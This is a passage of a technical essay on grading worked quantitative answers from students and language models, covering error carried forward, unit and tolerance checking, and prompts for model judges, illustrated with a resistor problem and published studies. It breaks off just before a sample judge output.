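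The A mark in C's row follows the practice in physics exams. Pearson (2021) does not usually give a separate mark for the unit, but a student who omits the unit or gets it wrong normally loses the final mark of the calculation. The unit and the final answer therefore share one mark, so a student who leaves out a prefix can't lose two. There is no unit penalty when the question supplies the units or is a "show that" question, which asks the student to derive a given result. Under Edexcel (2021), another physics scheme, examiners should not penalise the same missing or incorrect unit more than once in a question, or penalise a student for writing "Watt" or "w" for the unit. In AQA's *Mark scheme* (2022) for A-level physics, unit penalties can affect no more than two marks on a paper. The same scheme has a mark for significant figures, which a student can earn even if the calculation is wrong,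 as long as there is some working.

Mathematics examiners are more lenient about units. Pearson (2024) does not usually treat missing or incorrect units as an accuracy error in mechanics questions. A student can therefore lose a mark for a unit error in a physics exam but not for the same error in a mathematics exam from the same company. Neither practice is wrong, since the importance of units differs between the two subjects, but a rubric writer has to choose one.

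The guidance on mechanics also distinguishes method from accuracy. An equation earns the M mark only if it has the right number of terms, resolves the forces that need resolving and is dimensionally correct, meaning that both sides have the same kind of unit. D's formula is not dimensionally correct because it equates a power with a voltage. There is an exception for a student who writes m instead of mg for a weight, which counts as an accuracy error even though a mass is not a force. Leaving out the mass is a method error. Presumably Pearson regards the missing g as a slip and the missing mass as a misunderstanding. This distinction is a convention, and a model judge that has not been given it will classify such errors by its own rule.

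### Error carried forward as a procedure

The rule is easiest to apply consistently as a sequence of steps:

1. Find the first line that does not follow from the problem or from the lines above it. Charge the error to the criterion it violates.
2. Put the student's wrong value in place of the right one and recompute every later step that uses it, with a correct method.
3. Mark the later lines against the recomputed values. If a line differs, it contains a new error. Charge that one too and return to step 2.
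4. End the allowance if the error has made the rest of the problem easier or has led to an absurd result.

The first error in answer B is 12 / 6 = 3, which the grader charges to arithmetic. A current of 3 mA instead of 2 mA gives a power of (3 mA)² × 4 kΩ = 36 mW. B wrote 36 mW, so part (b) contains no new error. If B had written 32 mW, the grader would have charged a second arithmetic error.

A less obvious case is a student who writes 3 mA in part (a) and 16 mW in part (b). The second value agrees with the reference solution but not with the student's own current. The student may have noticed the slip and forgotten to correct part (a), or may have copied the answer. Recomputing part (b) from the student's current gives 36 mW, which reveals the mismatch. A program that only compares results with the reference would mark part (b) correct without flagging the mismatch.

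The procedure also covers method errors. A student who overlooks the 2 kΩ resistor and gets 3 mA fails the method criterion in part (a). If the student then writes (3 mA)² × 4 kΩ = 36 mW, the method in part (b) counts as right, since the power formula is correct and the student has already lost credit for the misunderstanding.

Step 4 prevents students from benefiting from an error. The International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics analysis and approaches paper 2 TZ2 HL markscheme* tells examiners to award fewer follow-through marks if a question becomes much simpler, and to consider what each mark is for. Suppose a student divides 12 by 6 and gets 1 mA. The power is then 1² × 4 = 4 mW, but because squaring 1 changes nothing, the number alone doesn't show that the student knows to square the current. The student should get credit for the method if they wrote out I²R, but not if they wrote only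 "4 mW".

The same scheme withholds the mark for a final answer if the error leads to an inappropriate value, such as a probability greater than 1 or an angle whose sine is 1.5. These values are impossible whatever the rest of the problem says, and a student should notice them. It makes sense to end the allowance only for results that are obviously absurd, or if the rubric has a criterion for physical plausibility. Nearly every wrong value contradicts the problem data somewhere, so a grader who withheld credit for every contradiction would almost never give the allowance. B's results, for example, contain such a contradiction. A 12 V source that delivers 3 mA supplies 36 mW, and B has all of it heating the 4 kΩ resistor, with nothing left for the other one.

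The boards differ on how widely they apply the allowance. In the International Baccalaureate scheme, it applies in full from one part of a question to the next. Within a part, work that uses an error can earn no further A marks, although it can still earn M marks. Under this scheme, B keeps the A mark for the power because the problem asks for the current separately. If the problem had asked only for the power, the same two lines would have lost that mark too. When the criteria are used for diagnosis, it is better to recompute within parts as well, so that the layout of the question does not determine whether a researcher records one arithmetic error or two.

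Boards also disagree about whether to give marks for results without working. The International Baccalaureate's 2011 *Further mathematics paper 2 SL markscheme* required working for any follow-through marks. The scheme for the newer course allows full marks in a short later part, even without working, if the student's result follows correctly from the earlier wrong one. The newer rule saves time and is often right, but it would give full marks in part (b) to anyone who wrote just "3 mA" and "36 mW", including a student who took the power as (12 V)² / 4 kΩ. The older rule is safer for language models, which can easily write out their working.

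Some errors lose no marks until a later part of the question. In one example from the specimen papers, a student gives the correct exact value, 8√2, then wrongly converts it to 5.65685 (it is about 11.3). The examiner ignores the conversion and awards the mark. If the student uses the wrong decimal in the next part, correct work there earns follow-through marks but not the final accuracy mark, so the student loses credit for the error only once.

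A student may also misread a value in the problem, which is neither a wrong method nor a calculation error. If the misreading does not change the character of the question or make it much simpler, examiners following Pearson's mathematics guidance mark the work as if the misread value were correct, then deduct two of the A or B marks earned in that part.

### The five answers with each fault charged once

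The table below shows new marks for the same five answers, this time separating faults from their consequences. "Not observed" means the student wrote nothing the grader could judge.

| Answer | Completeness | Method | Arithmetic | Units | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | met | both right |
| B | met | met | **fault in (a)** | met | both wrong, through the slip in (a) |
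| C | met | met | met | **fault in (b)** | (a) right; (b) wrong, through the lost prefix |
| D | met | **fault in (b)** | met | met | both right, (b) by coincidence |
| E | **fault in (b)** | met in (a), not observed in (b) | met in (a), not observed in (b) | met in (a), not observed in (b) | (a) right, (b) not observed |

B, C, D and E now have exactly one fault each, in four different columns. Several of the entries need defending.

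B's arithmetic is wrong only in part (a), since 3² × 4 is 36. The final answers to both parts are wrong, and the grader should say so, because a student who reads that 36 mW is "correct, allowing for the earlier error" may believe it is the right answer. Marking both answers wrong also shows the student how far the error spread. But both follow from the division error in part (a), so the grader should not deduct anything more for them.

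C's error belongs under units, because C kept the prefixes in the expression and went wrong only in combining them. This entry is the most debatable, because 0.016 and 16 are different numbers and the lost prefix could also count as an arithmetic error. The distinction makes no difference to someone who buys a resistor to withstand 16 W. But if C had converted everything to amperes and ohms and written 0.002² × 4,000 = 16, the units would have been right and the multiplication wrong, so the same answer of 16 W would belong under arithmetic.

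D's error counts only against method. Its final answer, 16 mW, is marked right because the final answer criterion covers only whether the result is correct. Many examiners would object. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, marked solutions to university physics problems and credited a final value only if sound reasoning supported it. That is reasonable when marks are supposed to reward understanding. But if the grader records D's answer as wrong, readers can no longer count the answers that are right for the wrong reason.

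E's missing part gets "not observed" for the same reason that it got "no work" before. If the grader marked method, arithmetic and units as failed, the student would lose credit four or five times for one omission. If the grader marked them as met because the page contains nothing false, students could avoid errors by leaving out work. The final answer needs slightly different treatment. When a researcher counts how many problems a model has solved, a problem with no final answer counts as unsolved.

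### The final answer as an outcome

The final answer column in this table lists results and the reasons for them, not separate faults. This is the better way to report it, because completeness, method, arithmetic and units describe what the student did, while the final answer describes how it turned out. If a grader also penalizes the final answer, a student with one fault that affects the result is penalized twice, while D is penalized once for a fault that happens not to affect it.

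Still, there are good reasons to give the final answer some weight of its own. People act on it, and an engineer who uses a wrong answer can burn out a component even if the method was sound. A score based only on the causes of errors, like the one Sun and colleagues use, also depends on the grader finding every cause. In the Georgia Tech set, a misread value may show up only in the final answer.

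These arguments support always recording the final answer, and in some settings making it decisive, but they don't require adding it to the same total as the other criteria. If a researcher reports the final answer in its own column, readers who care mostly about results can look there, and anyone who wants a combined score can still calculate one. A teacher who has to give a single overall grade can follow the physics examiners and deduct only one mark for a fault and the wrong result it causes.

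### Where model judges go wrong

All of these rules require a grader to follow an error through the rest of a solution, and language models are often too generous or too harsh when they do this. Donaldson and colleagues had several models grade handwritten solutions into which the researchers had planted common misconceptions. In one problem about the electric field between two plates, the student used a separation of 0.16 m instead of the given 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, treated this as a minor numerical error, carried it forward and gave 4 points out of 5. The human marker gave 1, reasoning that the wrong value invalidated both the field and the acceleration calculated from it.

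The human score is harder to defend than the model's. If the field is the voltage divided by the separation, the wrong value makes the field and the acceleration about 6% too small, but the physics is still correct. Pearson's rule for misread values would take off two marks, which gives 3 out of 5 if at least two of the five were accuracy marks. A stricter board that allowed no accuracy marks after an error within a part might give 1 or 2. Donaldson and colleagues point out that other human markers might have used different criteria. The case shows that when a rubric has no rule for carried errors, three of five points can depend on the grader's preference.

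The models agreed much more closely when no later work depended on the error. In a relativity problem, a student left out a required transformation at the end and wrote no partial working for it. Every model gave 7 out of 13, with the same points for each part.

The rule for deducting marks for linked errors also affects evaluations of models as solvers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both sometimes misread a diagram of a block on a slope and took a horizontal force to be parallel to the surface. The rest of their derivations followed from this misreading, and the human markers deducted heavily. A low score on such a problem can come from a poor grasp of mechanics or from one misread arrow, and markers can distinguish the two only if they score each criterion separately and carry errors forward.

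Too much generosity is the more common failure in *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems and compared four model judges' scores with those of experts. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the expert by two points or more on 64 answers. In 26 of these, the largest group, they disagreed about how severely to penalise an error, and Gemini often gave follow-through credit where the expert gave none.

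The widest gap in their examples is between scores of 2 and 11 out of 14. The student had to simplify a trigonometric function, find its value at 0, its period and the intervals where it increases, and then prove an inequality. When simplifying, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro flagged this as a major mistake, but gave full credit for the value at 0 and the period, and partial credit for the rest. It also noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one on the interval in question, which makes this case similar to answer D.

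Some of that credit is easy to justify, because the extra factor of 2 makes no difference at x = 0, where the sine is zero, and doesn't change the period. But the inequality is about the original function, and a proof about a different function doesn't establish it, even if the minimum is the same. Step 4 of the procedure would end the allowance there or at least reduce it. So 11 is too high, though many exam boards would give more than 2.

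The expert was severe because the rubric's points are cumulative. "3 points" next to a line means that everything up to that line is correct, and the judge is instructed to award the highest such value the student reached, which leaves little room for credit after an early error. The judge applied a rule that is common in schools but was not the rule of this exam. A second expert followed the actual rule without difficulty, marking 50 of the answers again and never differing from the first expert by two points or more.

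Mao and colleagues also tried a prompt with a "follow-through policy". Under this policy, when an answer is incomplete or unclear, the judge should infer what the student intended, continue the reasoning in the same direction to a finished solution, and then score only what the student wrote. If several readings are possible, the judge should choose the most charitable one. The name is misleading for anyone used to exam boards, because the policy differs from error carried forward, in which the marker starts from a definite wrong value and invents nothing.

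The policy did not help. Exact agreement with the experts barely changed, going from 37.7% to 36.6%, and the share of scores that were off by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 33.9%, or about 12 more answers. Mao and colleagues don't explain the increase. One plausible reason is that after a judge completes a student's argument, the quality of the completed version influences the score. For answer E, the policy would require the judge to work out the missing power before giving the student no credit for it.

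Another prompt in the same experiment is closer to the procedure above. It asks the judge to identify the first error and check whether the later steps are consistent with it. Large disagreements were again more frequent than with the basic prompt, at 34.8%. This suggests that instructions alone may not solve the problem, but the prompt left the cumulative rubric unchanged, so a judge that found the later steps consistent still had no rule for how much credit to give them.

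Judges can also penalize the same error twice. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used OpenAI's o3 to build a grader that scores competition proofs from 0 to 7 and takes the median of five runs. Its scores were more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%. The researchers read 50 proofs that had been badly misgraded and found that double penalties were among the common causes of low scores. A single conceptual error kept a proof from earning several checkpoints and also triggered a deduction for a major error, which could reduce a proof with substantial progress to 0. Another proof, written by o3, mislabelled one point in a valid geometric argument. The grader treated everything that depended on the label as unproven, whereas a grader applying error carried forward would have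 penalized the label only once.

Ma and colleagues' instructions for writing marking schemes already included a rule against stacking penalties, under which only the largest deduction applies. But an unearned checkpoint is not a deduction, so a proof can still lose the checkpoint's points and have a deduction applied as well. The scheme they print for a problem about polynomials avoids this more reliably. It gives 2 of the 7 points for proving a lemma and caps the score at 5 if the lemma is flawed. A proof that earns nothing for the lemma but is otherwise perfect already has 5 points, so the cap doesn't lower its score. A flat deduction of 2 points would have reduced it to 3.

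A rubric for a model judge should therefore state its rule for carried errors explicitly, including where the allowance ends and how many points to deduct for a misread value. The judge in the trigonometry example found the error and went wrong only in deciding how many points to deduct, which is another reason to leave deductions to a program. If the judge also reported the first faulty line and the wrong value, the program could recompute the later numbers as well. For the resistor problem, it would only have to replace 2 mA with 3 mA and check that the power comes to 36 mW. None of these studies tested this approach, and it would not help with proofs, where there is often no number to recompute.

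## Checking final answers and units

A program can check final answers and units largely without a model judge. GPT-4o was unreliable at this in the Georgia Tech study, even though its prompt contained the correct final answers and a note that a fraction and its decimal equivalent are both acceptable. Chen and colleagues list several correct answers that it criticised anyway:

| Student's answer | Reference | GPT-4o's objection |
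|---|---|---|
| 26.4 cents | $0.264 | Units misinterpreted |
| −16/6 Ω | −8/3 Ω | Wrong final answer |
| √74 cos(8t − 9.462°) | 8.602 cos(8t − 9.462°) V | Wrong amplitude |
| A power in watts | The same power in milliwatts | Milliwatts expected |

In the first case, GPT-4o wrote in its feedback that 26.4 cents is $0.264 but still told the student the answer was wrong. These four answers make good test cases for a program, which has to get them all right before anyone relies on it.

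### The procedure

The pseudocode below takes a response, the reference value with its unit, and a tolerance:

The final-answer check takes a model's response, a reference answer and a tolerance. It reads the answer from the last boxed result or, if nothing is boxed, from the last line starting with "answer". If it finds no answer, or several, it returns "unreadable".

    number, unit = split(answer)
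    x = parse(number)              # 0.016, 1.6e-2, 1.6 × 10^-2, 8/3, √74
    if parsing fails:  return "unreadable"

    number_match = close(x, ref.number, tolerance)

    if unit is missing:
        unit_verdict = "missing"
        if the question names a unit:  unit = that unit
        else:  return number_match, unit_verdict, "undecided"
    else if dimension(unit) differs from dimension(ref.unit):
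        return number_match, "wrong kind", "wrong"
    else:
        unit_verdict = "right kind"

    y = convert(x, from unit, to ref.unit)
    quantity = "right" if close(y, ref.number, tolerance) else "wrong"
    return number_match, unit_verdict, quantity
```

The dimension of a unit is the kind of quantity it measures, so watts and milliwatts have the same dimension and watts and volts do not. The program records two verdicts on the value. One compares the bare numbers and ignores the units, while the other compares the quantities after conversion. Here are the results for some answers to part (b) of the resistor problem, where the reference is 16 mW, and for three of the Georgia Tech cases:

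| Answer | Number | Unit | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 mW (answer A) | match | right kind | right |
| 0.016 W | no match | right kind | right |
| 16 W (answer C) | match | right kind | **wrong** |
| 16 V | match | wrong kind | wrong |
| 36 mW (answer B) | no match | right kind | wrong |
| 16, no unit | match | missing | undecided |
| 26.4 cents for $0.264 | no match | right kind | right |
| −16/6 Ω for −8/3 Ω | match | right kind | right |
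| √74, no unit, for 8.602 V | match | missing | right if the question asks for volts |

The last column determines the result for the final answer criterion. An answer fails the units criterion if its unit is missing or of the wrong kind, or if its number matches but the quantity is wrong, as in answer C. This mismatch nearly always comes from a missing or wrong unit prefix.

### Finding and reading the answer

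The final answer is easiest to extract if the prompt specifies where the model should put it. Nusrat asks for a box containing the value and the unit, and the grader reads the last box in the response. If there is no box, the grader looks for an answer line, then the last equation, then the last number. If a box contains a chain of equations, the grader takes the value after the last equals sign. A range or a list of alternatives fails, so a model can't improve its score by offering two values.

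Rules like these need to be tested before use. Before finalizing the benchmark, Nusrat tried it on four models and traced every failure of the three strongest by hand. Problems with the benchmark caused four of those failures, three of them because of how the grader parsed answer formats.

Researchers must also decide how to handle responses with no readable answer. Zheng and colleagues resolve them by hand where they can and leave the rest out of the scoring, while Nusrat counts them as failures. The choice can change a model's score considerably. Claude Fable 5.1 got 90.0% of all Nusrat's calculations right, but 98.5% of those it completed. The two figures differ because the provider's content filter blocked some responses and others broke off early. If the program records "unreadable" as a separate verdict, readers can calculate both figures.

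Parsing causes most of the remaining problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. In general science, where answers have units and more varied notation, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

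A checker's settings matter as much as the software. One audit in the survey tested four configurations of widely used checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, and two configurations of a single library disagreed on about half. Naming only the library therefore doesn't tell readers how strict the checking was. The audit also found that one checker gave false passes, accepting any answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. That tolerance is harmless for a pressure in pascals but not for a count.

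### Equivalent expressions

A parser that handles fractions reduces −16/6 and −8/3 to the same number. But a purely symbolic comparison would reject a match between √74 and 8.602, as GPT-4o did, because they differ by about 0.004%. The program has to evaluate the root and allow for rounding.

Errors in this step can also let wrong answers pass. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a checker, built on the Python algebra library SymPy, that accepted wrong answers because it read some expressions as the wrong type of object. The model's developers fixed this by using separate parsers for symbolic and numerical answers.

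When the answer is a formula, the program can subtract it from the correct formula and check whether the difference simplifies to zero, or evaluate both for several values of the variables. A single value is not enough, because a wrong formula like answer D's can match the correct one at that value.

The rules will always miss some equivalent forms of an answer, so researchers often have a model judge review the answers that the program rejects. In *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025), a rule-based checker with unit conversions scored 38.62% on a test set of physics answers. Adding GPT-4o as a second judge raised this to 58.58%, and adding a small model trained to compare physics answers raised it to 95.92%. The last figure is probably too high, since the researchers built the trained model's training and test data in the same way, by having GPT-4o rewrite answers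 in equivalent forms. Having a model review the program's rejections is still sensible, provided that someone checks whether the answers it accepts are correct.

### Converting and comparing units

Unit normalisation means converting equivalent units to one form before comparing them. Nusrat's grader uses the Python library pint for this, along with a list of spellings such as "cGy per MU". A library of physical units may not include cents, so the first Georgia Tech case could need an extra entry.

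Nusrat's tests of the grader are easy to copy. The grader accepted all 7,334 reference answers rewritten in an equivalent unit and rejected all 8,234 reference values paired with an incompatible unit.

Comparing dimensions catches an answer of 16 V for a power, but some different quantities share a dimension. The gray and the sievert are both joules per kilogram, but the gray measures absorbed radiation and the sievert weights it by biological effect. Nusrat's grader treats them as different quantities. In circuit problems, hertz and radians per second both have the dimension of one over time but differ by a factor of 2π. For such pairs, the rubric has to specify which unit the answer needs.

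Dimensionless results are harder still, because a dimension check can't distinguish an efficiency, a voltage gain and an angle in radians. The program should convert percentages, so that 25% equals 0.25, and degrees, so that 180° equals π. Angles also repeat every 360°, so a phase of −9.462° is the same as 350.538°, even though their relative error is about 3,800%. It is better to subtract the angles, remove whole turns and compare what is left with a fixed tolerance, such as 0.1°. To evaluate cos(8t − 9.462°), the program must first convert the phase to radians, because 8t is already in radians.

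A missing unit deserves a different verdict from a wrong one. Someone who reads "16" knows that something is missing and can ask, but "16 W" gives no such warning. Checkers differ on what a missing unit should cost:

- The judge's instructions in *CoSineVerifier* (2025) count a correct number without units as correct.
- The rule in *AutoVerifier* (2026) accepts a bare 6.79 for a torque of 6.79 N m only if the question itself asks for newton metres. If the question does not fix the unit, the checker gives no verdict.

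The second policy is safer, and the pseudocode uses it. The first may be good enough when only the final answer counts, but it would hide what a units criterion is meant to measure.

A score labelled "units" can also fail to measure whether the units are correct. *Physics-R1* (2026) uses a program to reward a model during training. The model earns 1 point for a final answer within 1% of the reference and another 0.15 if the solution contains units and SymPy recognises all of them, even if they are the wrong units. Answer C would earn the 0.15 because SymPy recognises the watt.

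### Choosing a tolerance

Most checkers use relative error, the difference between the given and reference values divided by the size of the reference value:

relative error = |given − reference| / |reference|

The same absolute limit would not work for every problem, because a difference of 0.1 mA is large for a current of 2 mA and negligible for one of 2 A.

The tolerance has to allow for rounding, including in the reference answer. A reference value of 3.5 m/s may stand for anything from 3.45 to 3.55 m/s, which is 1.4% in either direction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions this value because model judges were inconsistent about accepting answers more precise than the reference. Storing the reference with extra digits avoids the problem.

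Rounding in intermediate steps can matter more. Suppose the source in the resistor problem supplied 10 V instead of 12 V. The current would be 1.667 mA and the power 11.11 mW. A student who rounds the current to 1.67 mA gets 11.16 mW, which is off by 0.4%. One who rounds it to 1.7 mA gets 11.56 mW, which is off by 4%, because squaring the current doubles its relative error. With a tolerance of 1%, the first student passes and the second fails. The rubric should either specify how many digits to keep or allow for this rounding.

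Nusrat derived the tolerances from the problems themselves. For each type and level of problem, the procedure was:

1. Take 300 problems and change every decimal input at random by up to 0.05%, twenty times per problem.
2. Record the largest change in each problem's answer, and take the value that 99% of the problems stay below.
3. Add the rounding of the final answer.
4. Choose the smallest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covers the sum.

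The tolerance was 1% for most problem types. Nusrat widened it to 2% for one type, in which models have to calculate and round several intermediate distances, because rounding the distances alone could shift the answer by up to 1%.

Every tolerance also hides some real errors. Nusrat programmed 97 typical mistakes and calculated how often the grader would reject the resulting answers. The grader rejected a mistake in 71% to 100% of cases if it typically changed the result by at least twice the tolerance, but in at most 48% of cases if the typical change was smaller than the tolerance. In the hardest calibration problems, it never rejected an answer for leaving out either of two small corrections. Realistic results for those problems also lie so close together that one fixed guess was within the 0.5% tolerance for 29% of the problems.

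Widening the tolerance may change scores only slightly. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) regraded six models' answers to 670 atmospheric science problems with tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. Going from 5% to 20% raised scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, so most of the wrong answers were far off. Wrong reference values had a larger effect. The researchers judged 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems to be defective, and removing them raised the models' scores by 6 to 18 points.

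Relative error is undefined when the reference is zero, because the formula divides by the reference, and it is too strict when the reference is close to zero. For a reference of exactly zero, Ran and colleagues' grader accepts any value up to 0.05. Whether an answer passes then depends on the unit. A current of 40 mA would pass if the program works in amperes, where it is 0.04, but fail in milliamperes, where it is 40. An absolute tolerance should therefore have a unit and fit the problem. In a circuit with currents of about 2 mA, 0.02 mA would be reasonable. The program can then accept an answer that meets either the relative or the absolute limit.

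Temperatures need the same care because the Celsius scale has an arbitrary zero. An answer of 21 °C for a reference of 20 °C is off by 5% in degrees Celsius but by only 0.3% in kelvins. With a 5% tolerance on the Kelvin scale, even 34 °C would pass. A fixed tolerance, such as half a degree, gives the same result on both scales. The program must also distinguish temperatures from temperature differences, because 20 °C is 293.15 K, but a rise of 20 °C is a rise of 20 K.

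### Partial credit and the TPS-CalcBench rule

Zheng and colleagues give partial credit for coming close:

| Relative error | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Exact | 1.0 |
| 1% to under 10% | Acceptable | 0.7 |
| 10% to under 50% | Order-correct | 0.3 |
| 50% or more | Wrong | 0 |

If a problem asks for several quantities, the outcome score is a weighted average of the scores for each quantity. Answer B scores zero on this scale because its current of 3 mA is off by 50% and its power of 36 mW is off by 125%.

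Bands like these suit rough estimates, but small errors can matter in other calculations. Some models left a distance correction out of Nusrat's radiotherapy calculations, which changes the result by 3.0% to 6.5%. In a clinic, every patient treated with that setup would receive that much extra radiation. The answer would count as "acceptable" on Zheng and colleagues' scale and score 0.7, but it would fail under Nusrat's 1% tolerance.

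Zheng and colleagues report a unit mismatch but do not let it override the numerical score, because a wrong unit and a wrong number are different kinds of failure. The effect of this rule on answer C depends on what the program compares:

| Answer to (b) | Score, bare numbers | Score, quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 16 mW (answer A) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 W (answer C) | 1.0 (error 0%) | 0 (error 99,900%) |
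| 0.016 W | 0 (error 99.9%) | 1.0 (error 0%) |

If the program compares only the numbers, C gets full marks for a power that is a thousand times too large, and a student who correctly writes 0.016 W gets none. A simple comparison of unit names would report a mismatch for both, so it wouldn't distinguish them either. Comparing quantities, with each number and its unit taken together, marks C's answer wrong and the student's right.

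The rule is therefore safe only after conversion, and only if the unit measures the right quantity. Volts can't be converted into a unit of power, so a numerical score of 1.0 for 16 V would be meaningless. The match between the numbers is still worth recording because it shows that C's arithmetic was correct, but it should not count as a correct final answer.

### A fault of the checker and a fault of the model

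A low score on a units test can come from the checker or from the model. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, found clear examples of both. The study uses 3,600 short word problems about volumes, lengths, distances and speeds, each with an exact answer. Many are repeated with the same quantities written as a fraction instead of a decimal, in scientific notation, as a percentage, in words or in a smaller unit. Each of these five types has 1,000 rewritten prompts, for a total of 8,600 prompts including the originals.

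Five open-weight systems answered the problems: Qwen3.5-4B, two compressed versions of Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. The prompt required a final line with a number and a unit but didn't specify a format for the number. The parser accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10^4, which is how most people would write it.

Atta-Duncan therefore scored the rejected answers again after a fixed clean-up. It removed formatting marks, ignored capitalisation in the label of the final line and rewrote "× 10^4" as "e4". The same parser then read the answers again, without a model judge. These are the shares of correct answers before and after the clean-up on the problems in scientific notation, and after it on the problems with converted units:

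| System | Scientific notation, strict | Scientific notation, cleaned | Converted units, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .347 | .985 | .998 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (4-bit) | .145 | .902 | .997 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (8-bit) | .226 | .886 | .999 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .017 | .988 | .971 |
| Mistral Small 4 | .005 | .996 | .699 |

GPT-OSS-20B got 988 of 1,000 answers right when adding large volumes, but the strict parser could not read 971 of them, so the model seems almost unable to do the task when scored that way. Most of the remaining shortfall for the two larger Qwen systems comes from responses that reached the length limit. Without those responses, both score above .98.

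The clean-up did not help Mistral Small 4 with converted units. It scored .980 on problems in their original units and .699 on the same problems when the lengths or volumes were in a smaller unit. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 differed from the right one by an exact power of ten. One problem asked for the total length, in metres, of 11 boards of 330 cm each. The model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres and then gave its final answer as 3,630 metres. Answer C contains the same mistake, a correct number with the wrong unit.

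Relabelling can't explain all 265 errors, because the units in the study differ by factors of 100 or 1,000 and 96 of the answers were off by a factor of 10, which suggests a failed attempt at conversion. Nearly all the power-of-ten errors came from two of the four problem types, repeated lengths and fractions of a container's capacity. Mistral Small 4 answered without a reasoning step, usually in about a dozen tokens, so the result is little evidence about models that write out the conversion.

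Atta-Duncan also tried to catch errors without a reference value by asking each system the same question with the numbers written in different ways and flagging any disagreement between the answers. This produced 122 flags on 120 problems per system, and only one flag pointed to a real error. Disagreement between versions is a poor substitute for a reference value on problems that a model usually gets right.

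### How models lose track of units

Models may make such errors because they don't necessarily convert two quantities to the same unit before comparing them. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close.

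The researchers then tried to predict one model's preferences between nearly equal metric lengths. The difference in length explained only 2% of the variation, while two simple cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The two cues conflict in the example, since 110 is the larger number and the metre is the larger unit. When the researchers altered the parts of the model's internal activity that represent these cues, its answers shifted accordingly.

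Deciding whether 26.4 cents equals $0.264 is the extreme case of a close comparison because the two amounts are identical. Sasaki and colleagues tested fairly small models that answered immediately, so the finding may not apply to a model that reasons first. It is still a good reason to have a program convert units.

Losing track of a unit in the middle of a solution is more dangerous, because the later steps can look normal. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes a model that calculated 42 pills per week and later used the figure as 42 pills per day. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of models that help to build physics simulations, one model took the molar mass of carbon as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012, which made a later calculation wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Another entered a gas velocity of 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s, and nobody noticed until thirteen prompts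 later. Recalculating the velocity from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube size revealed the error, which a unit check would have missed because the unit was right.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested this more systematically. They gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school mathematics problem and had them finish it. In some versions, they had correctly converted an intermediate result to another unit, for instance from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds. This lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 86.2%. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, lost 33 percentage points and GPT-4o mini lost 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 2. A planted arithmetic error lowered average accuracy more, by 18 points, but it often prompted models to check the working. The researchers write that the unit changes "frequently cascade silently".

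The checker may have caused part of the nine-point drop. The reference answers are plain integers, and many of the questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't specify a unit. In one example, GPT-4o mini answered 9,600 seconds, or 160 minutes, to a question that asked for minutes. A checker that compares only integers would reject that answer even if the reference were 160. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution with these results, and comparing quantities instead of bare integers would have shown how many of the failures were real.

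The strongest models also make errors of scale, though rarely. Nusrat read every answer from the four best models that the grader had rejected. Only five contained a real error, and in three of those the dose was off by a factor of ten.

Unit errors are easy to flag because the ratio of the given value to the reference value often hints at the cause. A ratio of 1,000 suggests a lost prefix, 60 or 3,600 a confusion of time units, and 7 a confusion of weeks and days. A program can easily include the ratio in its report, but it can't tell a mistaken unit from a misplaced decimal point, which also produces powers of ten. A person or a model judge still has to find the line where the error occurred.

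## Judging completeness, method and arithmetic with a language model

Judging completeness, method and arithmetic requires reading the working. When a language model does this, its verdicts depend a good deal on what it receives and what it has to write down.

### What the judge needs

A model judge should receive:

- the problem, including anything the student could see in a diagram
- a reference solution
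- the student's whole answer
- the definition of the criterion, including what to ignore
- an example at each level
- a fixed output format, with the evidence before the verdict

Here is a prompt for the method criterion in part (b) of the resistor problem:

```
Judge one criterion, METHOD, for part (b) of this problem.

Problem: A 12 V source feeds a 2 kΩ and a 4 kΩ resistor in series.
(a) Find the current. (b) Find the power in the 4 kΩ resistor.

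Reference solution (one valid route; others may be valid too):
(a) I = 12 V / 6 kΩ = 2 mA   (b) P = I²R = (2 mA)² × 4 kΩ = 16 mW

Student's answer: [answer]

METHOD is "met" if the student uses a power formula that is true in general, with the current or voltage of the 4 kΩ resistor. Arithmetic slips, rounding, units and whether the result is right do not affect this criterion.

Examples:
met            (3 mA)² × 4 kΩ = 36 mW   true formula, wrong current
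not met        (12 V)² / 4 kΩ = 36 mW   not this resistor's voltage
not observed   16 mW                    no working

Fill in these fields in this order:
quote:     the line that sets up the power, copied exactly
formula:   the same line in symbols
test:      what this formula and the reference formula give at 18 V
verdict:   met, not met or not observed
```

For answer D, a judge that follows the instructions should return:

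```
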